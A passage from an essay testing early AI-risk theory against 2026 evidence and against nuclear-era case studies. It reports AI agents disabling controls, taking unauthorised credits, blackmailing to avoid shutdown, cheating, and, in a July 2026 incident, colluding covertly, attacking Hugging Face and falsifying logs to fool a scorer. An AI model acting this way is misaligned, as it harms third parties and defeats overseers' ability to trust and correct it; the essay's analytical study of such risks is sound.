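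In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by giving ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to preserve a training run before a cost-control system ends it. It can save a copy and request an extension, or disable the cost controls. In another, a cloud budget is running short, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. The prompts contain no instruction to take the shortcut.

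Each task had eight versions, which differed in ways such as whether anyone was watching, how clearly the rules forbade the shortcut, and whether the official route worked. With three repetitions, this made 1,680 runs. A program scored them from the final state of the files and controls, so the scores did not depend on what a model wrote about its reasons. The researchers corrected two cases after reading the records.

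The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%) across all eight versions, including two in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, with a combined rate of about 17%, compared with an average of about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

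This gives some support to Omohundro over the view that models are copying fiction. The shortcut became more common when it was the only way to finish, as one would expect if the agent was using it as a means to an end. If models were mainly acting out stories about machines that dread being switched off, one might expect dramatic wording to matter more than a blocked procedure. *Lessons from a Chimp* reports similar behaviour in models playing a very strong chess program. They occasionally altered the board, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play.

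The experiment helps much less in deciding between Omohundro's theory and the engineering view, because a system trained to finish tasks would also take the shortcut when nothing else worked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not attribute the behaviour to any particular cause, and they say it need not involve strategic planning against human interests.

The low rate is hard to count for or against Omohundro's prediction, because the prediction concerns tendencies that nobody has counteracted, and developers train their models to follow rules. Rates of 0.5%, 5% and 50% are all compatible with it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preserving behaviour in recent experiments to instrumental convergence, and points out that the theory long predates language models. Anticipating this behaviour is a real achievement, but the theory never included a number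 that an experiment could contradict.

There is no direct evidence for the catastrophic version of the claim. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of systems gaming their specifications, but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests that present systems are probably too unsophisticated to seek power in this way. That may well be right, but a defender of the theory could offer the same explanation if the theory were false.

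### Cheating, and an unexpected consequence

The prediction that AI would exploit the literal wording of its objective and miss the intent has the best record. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that developers rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Developers rewarded another system based on the height of a toy brick's top edge, so it stood the brick on end instead of stacking it.

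Rival theories also predicted that AI systems would game the measures used to judge them. Teachers see pupils do this when they prepare for an exam without learning the subject, and an engineer could expect the same of software without any theory of superintelligence. These cases show that the early writers were right to worry, but they give little reason to trust the rest of their theory.

Thorstad also doubts that the examples carry over to language models, which understand requests much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its reply is evidence that it understood the request, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has tools and a score to reach.

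Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, published in 2025, gave models that kind of freedom in fictional companies. Amodei says that when Claude learned it was going to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and that other developers' leading models often did the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class this as a high-stakes test with an explicit threat of replacement, and note that the models behaved differently when they thought they were being evaluated. So the experiments show that models can act this way under strong provocation, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

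In another Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began behaving destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks the model concluded it must be a "bad person" and took on the other traits of one. Anthropic then told Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the developers understand their environments. According to Amodei, this stopped the other destructive behaviour. The experiment used real production training environments, so it is less open to the objection that researchers had built an artificial trap.

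Instrumental convergence probably would not have led anyone to propose permission to cheat as a remedy. If the destructive behaviour came from a general drive for power, that permission should have made little difference. The result fits much better with the view that models copy human characters, because human writing associates breaking rules with other kinds of bad conduct. The early writers did expect training to produce motives that nobody intended, but how this happened and how Anthropic fixed it would have surprised most of them.

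### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was not designed to tempt them to misbehave. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that turned to cheating had usually received impossible tasks by accident. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the automated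 scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

This is a case of agents exploiting the letter of an objective. They also acquired access and computing resources that nobody had granted them, as Omohundro would have expected. They tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained some falsification, though the investigators saw only small-scale instances. Whenever the agents gave a reason for it, the reason was to fool the automated scorer. They therefore deceived an overseer in a limited sense, which is quite different from the patient deception of humans that Bostrom described.

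The evidence on self-preservation partly contradicts the theory. Some agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own tasks, and several ended their runs early as a result. An agent that cared only about passing its own test should not have volunteered. Perhaps the agents had acquired a shared goal for which any single run was expendable, but the theory did not predict that they would. Some volunteers also had little to lose, because the agents that recruited them looked for others with little of their budget left.

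Omohundro also predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption", meaning whatever they use to judge their own success. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to corrupt the scorer. This seems to fit poorly with his prediction but does not strictly refute it, since the scorer belonged to OpenAI and the agents may have valued something else. Whether a trained agent will guard its measure of success or cheat it depends on what training has taught it to value, which cannot be deduced from the theory.

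In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that she began with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident. She had expected a few separate escapes and thought the agents wanted to steal answers. She had not expected them to cooperate on such a scale or to help one another at their own expense. A commenter suggested, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment became useful ways to do so. That explains much of the cheating but explains the sacrifices less well.

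METR's evidence has important limits. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions unless it noted otherwise. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous records. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which one would most need to know to decide between the theories.

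### Was it hard to convey human values?

Older stories about AI often involve a machine that takes a wish literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett thinks language models have undermined this part of the argument. GPT-4 was about as good as an ordinary person at identifying which outcomes people would consider good or bad, and it generally did what users meant. Barnett argued that people could use a later model of this kind as an adequate description of human values. Such a description would not make an AI pursue those values, but MIRI had said that even obtaining it would be difficult.

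Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict human approval, and that the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. Barnett had not said that Yudkowsky expected such a struggle, so much of the exchange was beside the point. The old documents give each side some support. MIRI's 2017 agenda said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them, as Yudkowsky argues. But Soares also wrote that designing a process for learning values was critical, and language models have made at least part of that work look easier than he expected.

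Bensinger argued that the remaining part should be harder because an AI with false beliefs makes mistakes that training can correct, while an AI with the wrong preferences may still predict the world perfectly well. A critic answered that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise wrong answers. Bensinger replied that this does not distinguish an AI with the right goal from one with an unrelated goal that has learned to comply because compliance is useful, since both would pass the same training.

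METR found that agents in the July incident recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The investigators also describe one agent that declined after judging the activity malicious. Knowing what people would think of the attack wasn't enough to stop most of the others. However, their behaviour doesn't show whether a superintelligence trained to hold human values would hold them.

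### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares more broadly of explaining each new observation only after it arrives. They argue that a theory about how deep learning shapes motives should also make predictions about existing systems, though they do not demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They say that neither man foresaw language models or predicted that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that critics think their own work will destroy the world.

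Yudkowsky and Soares think that a model's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, since developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's friendly behaviour like this. They argue that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution, on which the book relies. Natural selection can alter only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They therefore compare training to human upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too. They think developers mostly get what they train for.

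The book's online appendix lists observed faults, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery of users, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of alien drives predicts these faults, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is recognisably human and that such behaviour is rare.

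The list is good evidence against the view that making AI nice is easy. But Amodei doesn't hold that view, and he isn't unusual among people who build these systems. A critic who expects models to misbehave for many different reasons would also have expected such a list. The evidence would favour alien drives over that critic's view only if it included faults that imitating humans and ordinary score-chasing would be unlikely to produce.

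The July incident gives some support both to the view that AI agents behave like humans and to the view that they are alien. Cotra writes that agents pressured one another into sacrifices "in a very human way". But they also tried to falsify the records of their actions while leaving their written reasoning untouched, although a scorer with full access could have read it. A human cheat would be unlikely to leave such evidence. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers do not look at their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, this odd behaviour came from their training history, and neither "human" nor "alien" describes it very well.

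One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to the essay that arguments about AI risk often have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a reasonable defence of warning early, but it also means that years of good behaviour could not count for much against the warning. Another commenter thought the dispute about alien preferences was a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent might also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons. I think this is the better reply, because familiar motives would not make the danger any smaller.

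Barnett and colleagues predicted that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tests. Eight months later OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, which is consistent with that prediction, although the scale had no public precedent. Barnett and colleagues were also confident that developers would find and patch such problems. That confidence now seems less justified, because OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training in May.

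### Amodei's criticism, and the replies

Amodei accepts much more of the danger than Barnett and colleagues do, but he also objects to deriving it from first principles. In the pessimists' argument, as he describes it, developers train a model on a great variety of tasks. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns either to want power or to reason in ways that lead it to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task. The argument depends on a guess about how a model will generalise from its training, even though each step sounds plausible.

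He also questions the assumption that an AI works out its methods solely from its goal. Later training seems mainly to select among the characters, or "personas", that a model has picked up from human writing. It can teach the model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. A model might therefore learn to ask permission as part of the job, without working out whether asking serves a deeper purpose.

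Amodei thinks such models could still be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals, or come to believe that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He says none of these is exactly power-seeking, though a model could also have a power-hungry personality. Some critics say that experiments entrap models by placing them in situations that invite bad behaviour. He replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until afterwards.

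His position is easier to defend than the pessimists' partly because it commits him to less. "Something strange may go wrong" is compatible with almost any observation. He does make one claim with a date, that Anthropic could feasibly train Claude in 2026 so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its written principles. That will also be hard to score without an agreed threshold for "almost never".

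Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls part of this a straw man. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he denies that the case for worrying requires a machine obsessed with one narrow goal, and quotes Yudkowsky on the old example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky explains that he used one goal to keep the example simple, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave in the same dangerous way.

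Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals an AI has does not matter, but Thorstad's bank example shows that their content does. Adding staples to the list leaves the AI with the same reason to take control, but adding a strong aversion to overpowering people does not. Mowshowitz himself allows for such goals when he says that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict". Whether an AI would take power therefore depends on whether developers can reliably give it goals that contradict doing so, which is the alignment problem itself. Neither the usefulness of power nor the complexity of present models settles that question.

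Mowshowitz also predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over" its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as he thinks people do when they become very skilled in a field. Amodei disagrees, and later models could help settle the question. If more capable systems keep mixed motives that limit how they pursue their goals, Mowshowitz's prediction will look less likely. Amodei concedes that models become more coherent over long tasks as they improve, but a model can complete a long task coherently without having a single overriding purpose.

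Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the AI industry reverses the burden of proof by demanding certainty of disaster before changing course. This is a serious objection to building a dangerous machine while the argument continues, but it does not make the pessimists' forecasts more accurate.

### General tendencies did better than mechanisms and dates

How impressive these successes are depends partly on which year's expectations they are compared with. Omohundro begins his abstract by rejecting the idea that AI with harmless goals will be harmless, which many people found natural in 2007. His prediction did better than that idea, because systems given innocuous tasks have disabled controls and attacked a company without being told to. His theory has much less of an advantage over an experienced machine-learning engineer in 2026, who expects agents to find loopholes and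 use whatever access helps them.

More specific predictions generally did worse. The early writers described programs with explicit goals and did not foresee that fluent imitators of human text would come first. They did not explain how telling a model not to cheat could worsen its wider behaviour, or how permitting it to cheat could repair the damage. Even Cotra, who had studied these dangers for years and had read OpenAI's first account of the July attack, guessed wrongly about the agents' purpose. A general theory could have given OpenAI reason to watch for agents tampering with their tests, but the company could not have used it to predict that 1,200 of them would organise on a message board.

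Cotra has since made a more specific prediction than most of the older ones. She wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. That period ends at about the end of February 2027, although an agent could have the ability without anyone seeing it used.

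## When does reasoning ahead of experiment work, and why does it often fail?

Detailed predictions about AI have done worse than broad ones, partly because a detailed prediction needs several things to be true at once, and any of them could be wrong. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right regardless of whether the others are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed.

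A ten-step argument has a 60% chance of being right if each step is 95% likely to be right, but only an 11% chance if each is 80% likely. Someone reasoning about a machine that does not exist can seldom tell which of these figures is closer to the truth. Feedback removes much of this problem, because an engineer who can test the work after step five, and repair it if necessary, can start step six almost certain that the earlier steps are right.

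### Several routes to one conclusion

Defenders of long arguments reasonably reply that listing an argument's steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because another argument for the same conclusion may succeed even if this one fails. Suppose three independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, each with a 35% chance of being right. The chance that all three fail is 0.65^3, or about 27%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73%.

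This works only if the arguments are independent. Suppose the three arguments have ten steps each, but share their first five. The chance that all the shared steps hold is 0.9^5, or 59%. If they do, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the three remaining sets of five steps holds too. The chance that at least one complete argument holds is therefore 59% times 93%, or 55%. If the arguments share all ten steps, they are the same argument in three wordings, and the figure falls back to 35%.

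Steps within a single argument can depend on one another too. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of being true, and they are either all true or all false, the chance that all of them are true is 90%. Careful writers therefore estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply those estimates. Carlsmith did this with his six premises about power-seeking AI and arrived at roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. His estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, not the total risk from AI.

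Amodei thinks a model could become dangerous in various ways, but all of them also require that developers fail to notice or correct the problem and that the model be powerful enough to do great damage. Because they share these conditions, adding up their probabilities as though they were independent will overstate the danger.

The reply also supports warnings more than plans, because a disaster needs only one open route, while most plans fail if any step fails. Nothing in MIRI's plan for a Friendly AI, for example, could make up for a missing theory of agency. A planner can get the benefit of several routes by adding safeguards, any one of which would be enough. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail only once in a thousand. Most of that benefit disappears if the safeguards share a weakness, such as all failing when a model can detect that it is being watched.

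### When the evidence fits too many theories

Even a short chain of reasoning can fail when it extends a pattern from a few cases. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. The obvious prediction for six points is 32, but the answer is 31. The first five results fit both the doubling rule and the correct rule. A mathematician can still get 31 without drawing the six-point case, by working out how crossing lines divide a disc, because the geometry is completely known.

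Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that whole fields get stuck when they lack evidence to separate their theories. He compared this to statistical inference with little data, where many theories fit about equally well and people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed at the start. More argument does not narrow the choice. The field divides into schools, usually around charismatic founders, whose followers spend decades elaborating their founder's position and attacking the others. He thinks this happened in astronomy before the telescope and in most of medicine before the twentieth century. People inside such a field may find it exciting because there is always something new to argue about. Millidge thought AI alignment was probably already starting to get stuck in this way.

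Sometimes nobody is considering the correct theory. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. He thought its heat must come from matter falling together under gravity. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about. Thomson's calculation was reasonable for the heat source he assumed, so checking his arithmetic more carefully would not have revealed the error.

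Thomson did say that his estimate held unless there were undiscovered sources of heat. Geologists could not say what powered the Sun, but they had reason to think his calculation was missing something, because the rocks seemed to need far more time. A person who divides 100% of their confidence among the theories on a list leaves no room for the possibility that the list is missing something.

### Does practice usually come before theory?

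Millidge's main evidence against unaided reasoning was historical. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century without understanding why they worked. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s by adding a separate condenser. Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of what limits an engine's efficiency until 1824, and thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, took its mature form only in the 1870s. Similarly, steelmakers used the Bessemer process for decades before anyone had the materials science to explain it.

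He accepted that the order sometimes varies. Experiments with electricity came first, but radio grew out of the theory that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s, and physicists understood most of the theory of nuclear weapons before they built one. Even so, he could think of almost no major advance that came from reasoning alone, apart from Einstein's relativity, and he withdrew half of that example in a footnote.

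Millidge also cited evolution as a sign of how bad people are at reasoning their way to new conclusions. People had always known that children resemble their parents and that some creatures leave more descendants than others. Natural selection follows fairly directly, yet nobody worked it out properly until Darwin and Wallace. The example could equally support the case for reasoning ahead of experiment, because people had had most of the observations for centuries and were missing the argument.

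The history of steam gives little reassurance about AI. Boilers often exploded, sometimes killing many people, but engineers could learn from the wreckage because no explosion was large enough to stop the next engineer from trying again. Millidge saw this difficulty, and wrote that a gap of fifty years between the first superintelligences and a full theory of them would probably doom humanity. He wanted researchers to produce dangerous behaviour deliberately in weak models and study it. He said he would share Yudkowsky's pessimism if researchers could learn nothing about strong models from weak ones, and nobody could contain a strong one long enough to experiment on it.

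### The counterexamples

On LessWrong, a defender of theoretical work responded to this kind of history by listing foundational ideas that came from thought experiments, philosophy or mathematics. The list included relativity, Turing machines, information theory and Landauer's limit. These ideas relied on very different amounts of earlier observation.

Einstein's special relativity (1905) began with a conflict between two well-tested bodies of physics, Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism. Experimenters had also failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré reached much of the same mathematics at about the same time, which suggests that the existing evidence was already leading physicists toward the theory. General relativity (1915) is a better example of reasoning ahead of experiment,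 but Einstein still had facts to check it against. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. The unexplained part is 43 seconds of arc per century, which the final version of Einstein's theory matched after an earlier version had given about 18.

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine by considering what a human clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper, then proved that no such machine can solve certain problems. The proof needs no experiment, because Turing had defined the machine himself. He also claimed that the machine can compute anything a step-by-step method can, which his definition alone does not establish. One reason people believe this claim is that Alonzo Church and others started from quite different definitions and arrived at exactly the same set of computable functions. Engineers could not learn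 from any of these definitions how to build a reliable computer.

Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) grew out of decades of work on telegraphs and telephones. He proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. He showed that codes approaching this limit exist, but not how to design practical ones, and engineers did not come close to the limit until the 1990s, about 45 years later.

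Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Physicists did not confirm this in a laboratory until 2012, but Landauer had derived it from thermodynamics, which began with attempts to understand steam engines.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that the list was selective because people remember the beautiful theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The defender replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method with few successes can be worth using if those successes are valuable enough. That is reasonable, but experimenters usually find out which of their ideas to discard, while a theorist with no observations to check may not. One researcher in the same exchange, who works on the mathematics of agents, said that after more than three years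 there was still no theory definite enough to test, and that it might take a few more years. Such slow progress is acceptable in pure research but is a serious weakness in a safety plan with a deadline.

Except for Turing, the people behind these successes reasoned from many established results. They had not run the decisive experiment, but earlier experiments had tested most of their premises. It is therefore useful to ask how much tested knowledge goes into a theory of AI.

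### Would a nuclear bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat more air, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere, and nobody would get a second try. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe could not call ignition impossible. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

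Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, although people often cite it as the calculation that showed the test was safe to attempt. It is still the best record of the reasoning. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose. A reaction can spread only if the gains are larger. The losses were fairly well understood, because hot electrons give off X-rays and air is transparent enough to let the X-rays escape.

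The gains depended on the rate of fusion, which was unknown, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted what they called a policy of exaggerating the dangers. They assumed that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic likely reaction. At first, they also assumed that all of this energy would stay where the reaction produced it. Even with these assumptions, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature they considered.

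The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, so they also calculated what it would take to reach the most worrying temperatures. The bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, which would take the energy released by completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of material. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Even so, they did not claim certainty. In their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

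The fact that Trinity did not ignite the atmosphere is poor evidence that the reasoning was good, because nobody would have survived to report the opposite result. Later measurements are better evidence because they could have shown that the reasoning was wrong. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure reactions between nitrogen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke write that the nuclei proved less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed, so the report had erred on the safe side, as intended.

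However, they overlooked that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air. This did not affect the conclusion about ignition, but it shows the limits of the method, because exaggerating the dangers in a calculation does not protect against effects that the calculation leaves out.

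### Castle Bravo and a convincing explanation

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The data sheet *Operation Castle* gives its yield as 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the designers had expected five or six megatons, so the yield was two and a half to three times their prediction. Other accounts put the ratio nearer to two. Radioactive fallout fell on inhabited islands.

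The usual explanation would be a good example of a missing step in an argument. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a fusion fuel, and supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons from fusion can also split lithium-7, which produces more tritium. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the unexpected yield to this "tritium bonus".

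Bates and Chadwick (2024) of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. They agree that nobody had studied the reaction in detail before the test, and that the laboratory's estimate of how often it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, repeated the calculation with their own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations contained some other fault, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure, but say nobody may ever know the real cause.

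Their simulations are in an internal report, so outsiders can't check the details. The two laboratories may also rely on some of the same measurements, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Still, Bates and Chadwick have better information than the popular histories, and they contradicted a story their own laboratory had repeated in internal documents.

The lithium story fitted everything most people knew. A reaction had been neglected, its measured rate rose sharply within months of the test, and the explosion had been far larger than predicted. The story survived for about seventy years. The test clearly showed the designers that their prediction was wrong, but they could not tell from a single yield figure which part of the calculation was at fault.

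Bravo's designers also differed from Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in seeking a best estimate of the yield, which can be too high or too low. People planning for fallout would have been safer using the largest yield that the designers could not rule out.

### A known defect at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, engineers had found by measurement before the disaster that an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the nuclear reaction in the lower part of the reactor. Operators controlled the reactor's power with rods containing a material that absorbs neutrons. They raised the rods to increase power and lowered them to reduce it, and in an emergency all the rods were supposed to go in. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When one of these rods was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.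 As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there could briefly speed up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a Soviet commission's finding that engineers had predicted the effect in theory. They then measured it in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer informed the other plants and said that changes would follow, but nobody made them.

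In February 1984, the reactor's designers sent a letter to several power stations, including Chernobyl. In an unofficial translation on Forgotten Chernobyl, an enthusiasts' website, they call the effect a known phenomenon and propose limiting how many rods operators could raise completely. If the translation is accurate, they were not more alarmed because the effect had never appeared when all the rods went in together. Some rods had always been partly lowered already, and these slowed the reaction at once.

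The reactor's safety therefore depended on how people ran it. On the night of 26 April 1986, after a delayed test and an unplanned fall in power, the operators had raised almost all the rods. The IAEA says many people had apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, but that those conditions then appeared "in almost every detail". It thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor, though what started the surge in power is not certain.

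The IAEA found that apparently nobody had thoroughly analysed the earlier warning signs, although the scientists responsible for the reactor had asked for such an analysis and said it would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The Soviet commission also concluded that the designers' proposed limit on raised rods would still have allowed a dangerous arrangement. Other proposals, such as redesigning the rods to remove the water below them, might have prevented the disaster.

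The official explanation of the accident had to be corrected too. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators. The advisers to the IAEA found their account plausible and did not look for alternatives. Other analysts then tried to reproduce the surge from the published data. Some found that the known causes were too weak to produce it, so they looked for an additional mechanism and suggested the rods, apparently first in the West. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. People who had never worked on the reactor had inferred a hidden defect from well-tested physics and a calculation that could not account for the surge.

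### What the three cases had, and what AI has

Of the three cases, the calculation about the atmosphere had the best foundations, and the people at Chernobyl had the clearest warning. The table compares all three with advanced AI on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | Ignition of the air | Castle Bravo | Chernobyl | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested laws | Good for energy losses, untested for fusion rates | Uncertain for materials inside the explosion | Good | Good for growth in capabilities, poor for motives |
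| Known components | A few kinds of nuclei in ordinary air | A new kind of fuel and design | Engineers had measured the rods' effect | Every number in a model is visible, but few have a known meaning |
| Margin of safety | Losses exceeded exaggerated gains | The yield far exceeded the prediction | Depended on operators leaving some rods partly lowered | Nobody can calculate one for a superintelligence |
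| Independent checking | Oak Ridge measured the reactions after Trinity | Livermore checked the lithium explanation about 70 years later | The regulator was not independent | Outsiders do some, usually on the developer's terms |
| People who act on the result | The answer was reassuring, so nobody had to stop | Los Alamos restudied lithium within months | Nobody corrected the rods | Varies, and competition makes delay costly |

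Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to tested laws, but they predict a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour. Researchers cannot yet calculate what goals a model will have from a description of its training programme.

Researchers can read and change any number inside a model they control, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and Millidge thought this access gave alignment a great advantage. But some language models, unlike nitrogen nuclei, behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so measurements of their behaviour may not apply outside the laboratory.

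AI differs most from the ignition calculation in its margins of safety. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could replace an unknown rate with the highest one that seemed physically plausible. Some AI researchers do something similar when they assume that a model is doing its best to deceive them and ask whether their safeguards would still work. This is sensible with a model whose abilities they can estimate. With a superintelligence, nobody knows what the worst case would be, so there is no upper limit to put into the calculation. No developer can therefore give the kind of assurance about a superintelligence that the 1946 report gave about the atmosphere, though this doesn't show that a superintelligence would be disastrous.

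Outside checking has begun, but investigators examined the July attack on Hugging Face only after it happened, and OpenAI set the scope of their work. In the IAEA's opinion, a competent independent review before the Chernobyl accident would surely have exposed the reactor's defects.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows why a warning is not enough. As with the reactor whose shutdown system could increase its power, people had seen an odd effect under conditions where it did little harm, and had not prevented it from appearing again where it mattered. The unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents were using in May were a much less obvious danger than the shutdown system, and it is not clear what OpenAI concluded from them at the time. But investigating them would not have required a deeper theory of intelligence.

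## Can tests on weaker AI systems take the place of reasoning in advance?

A developer who cannot calculate a safety margin for a superintelligence can still test the systems that come before it. Engineers made cars and aircraft much safer by building a version, watching it fail and correcting the next one, and AI companies work in a similar way. If this method kept working up to superintelligence, people would need little of the advance reasoning that the early plans depended on. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability, which includes the story of Viking 1, is the fullest argument that the method will not be enough.

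### The argument that there is only one try

The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Developers may one day build AI that could kill everyone if it tried. It could be one system or many acting together.
2. An experiment is safe only if people survive when it goes wrong, so researchers have to experiment on systems that cannot kill everyone.
3. Whatever method they develop must then work on systems that can. These differ from the tested systems in the respect that matters most, and probably in many others.
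4. A system that reasons well can tell whether it would win a fight with humanity. Good behaviour from one that would lose is poor evidence about one that would win.
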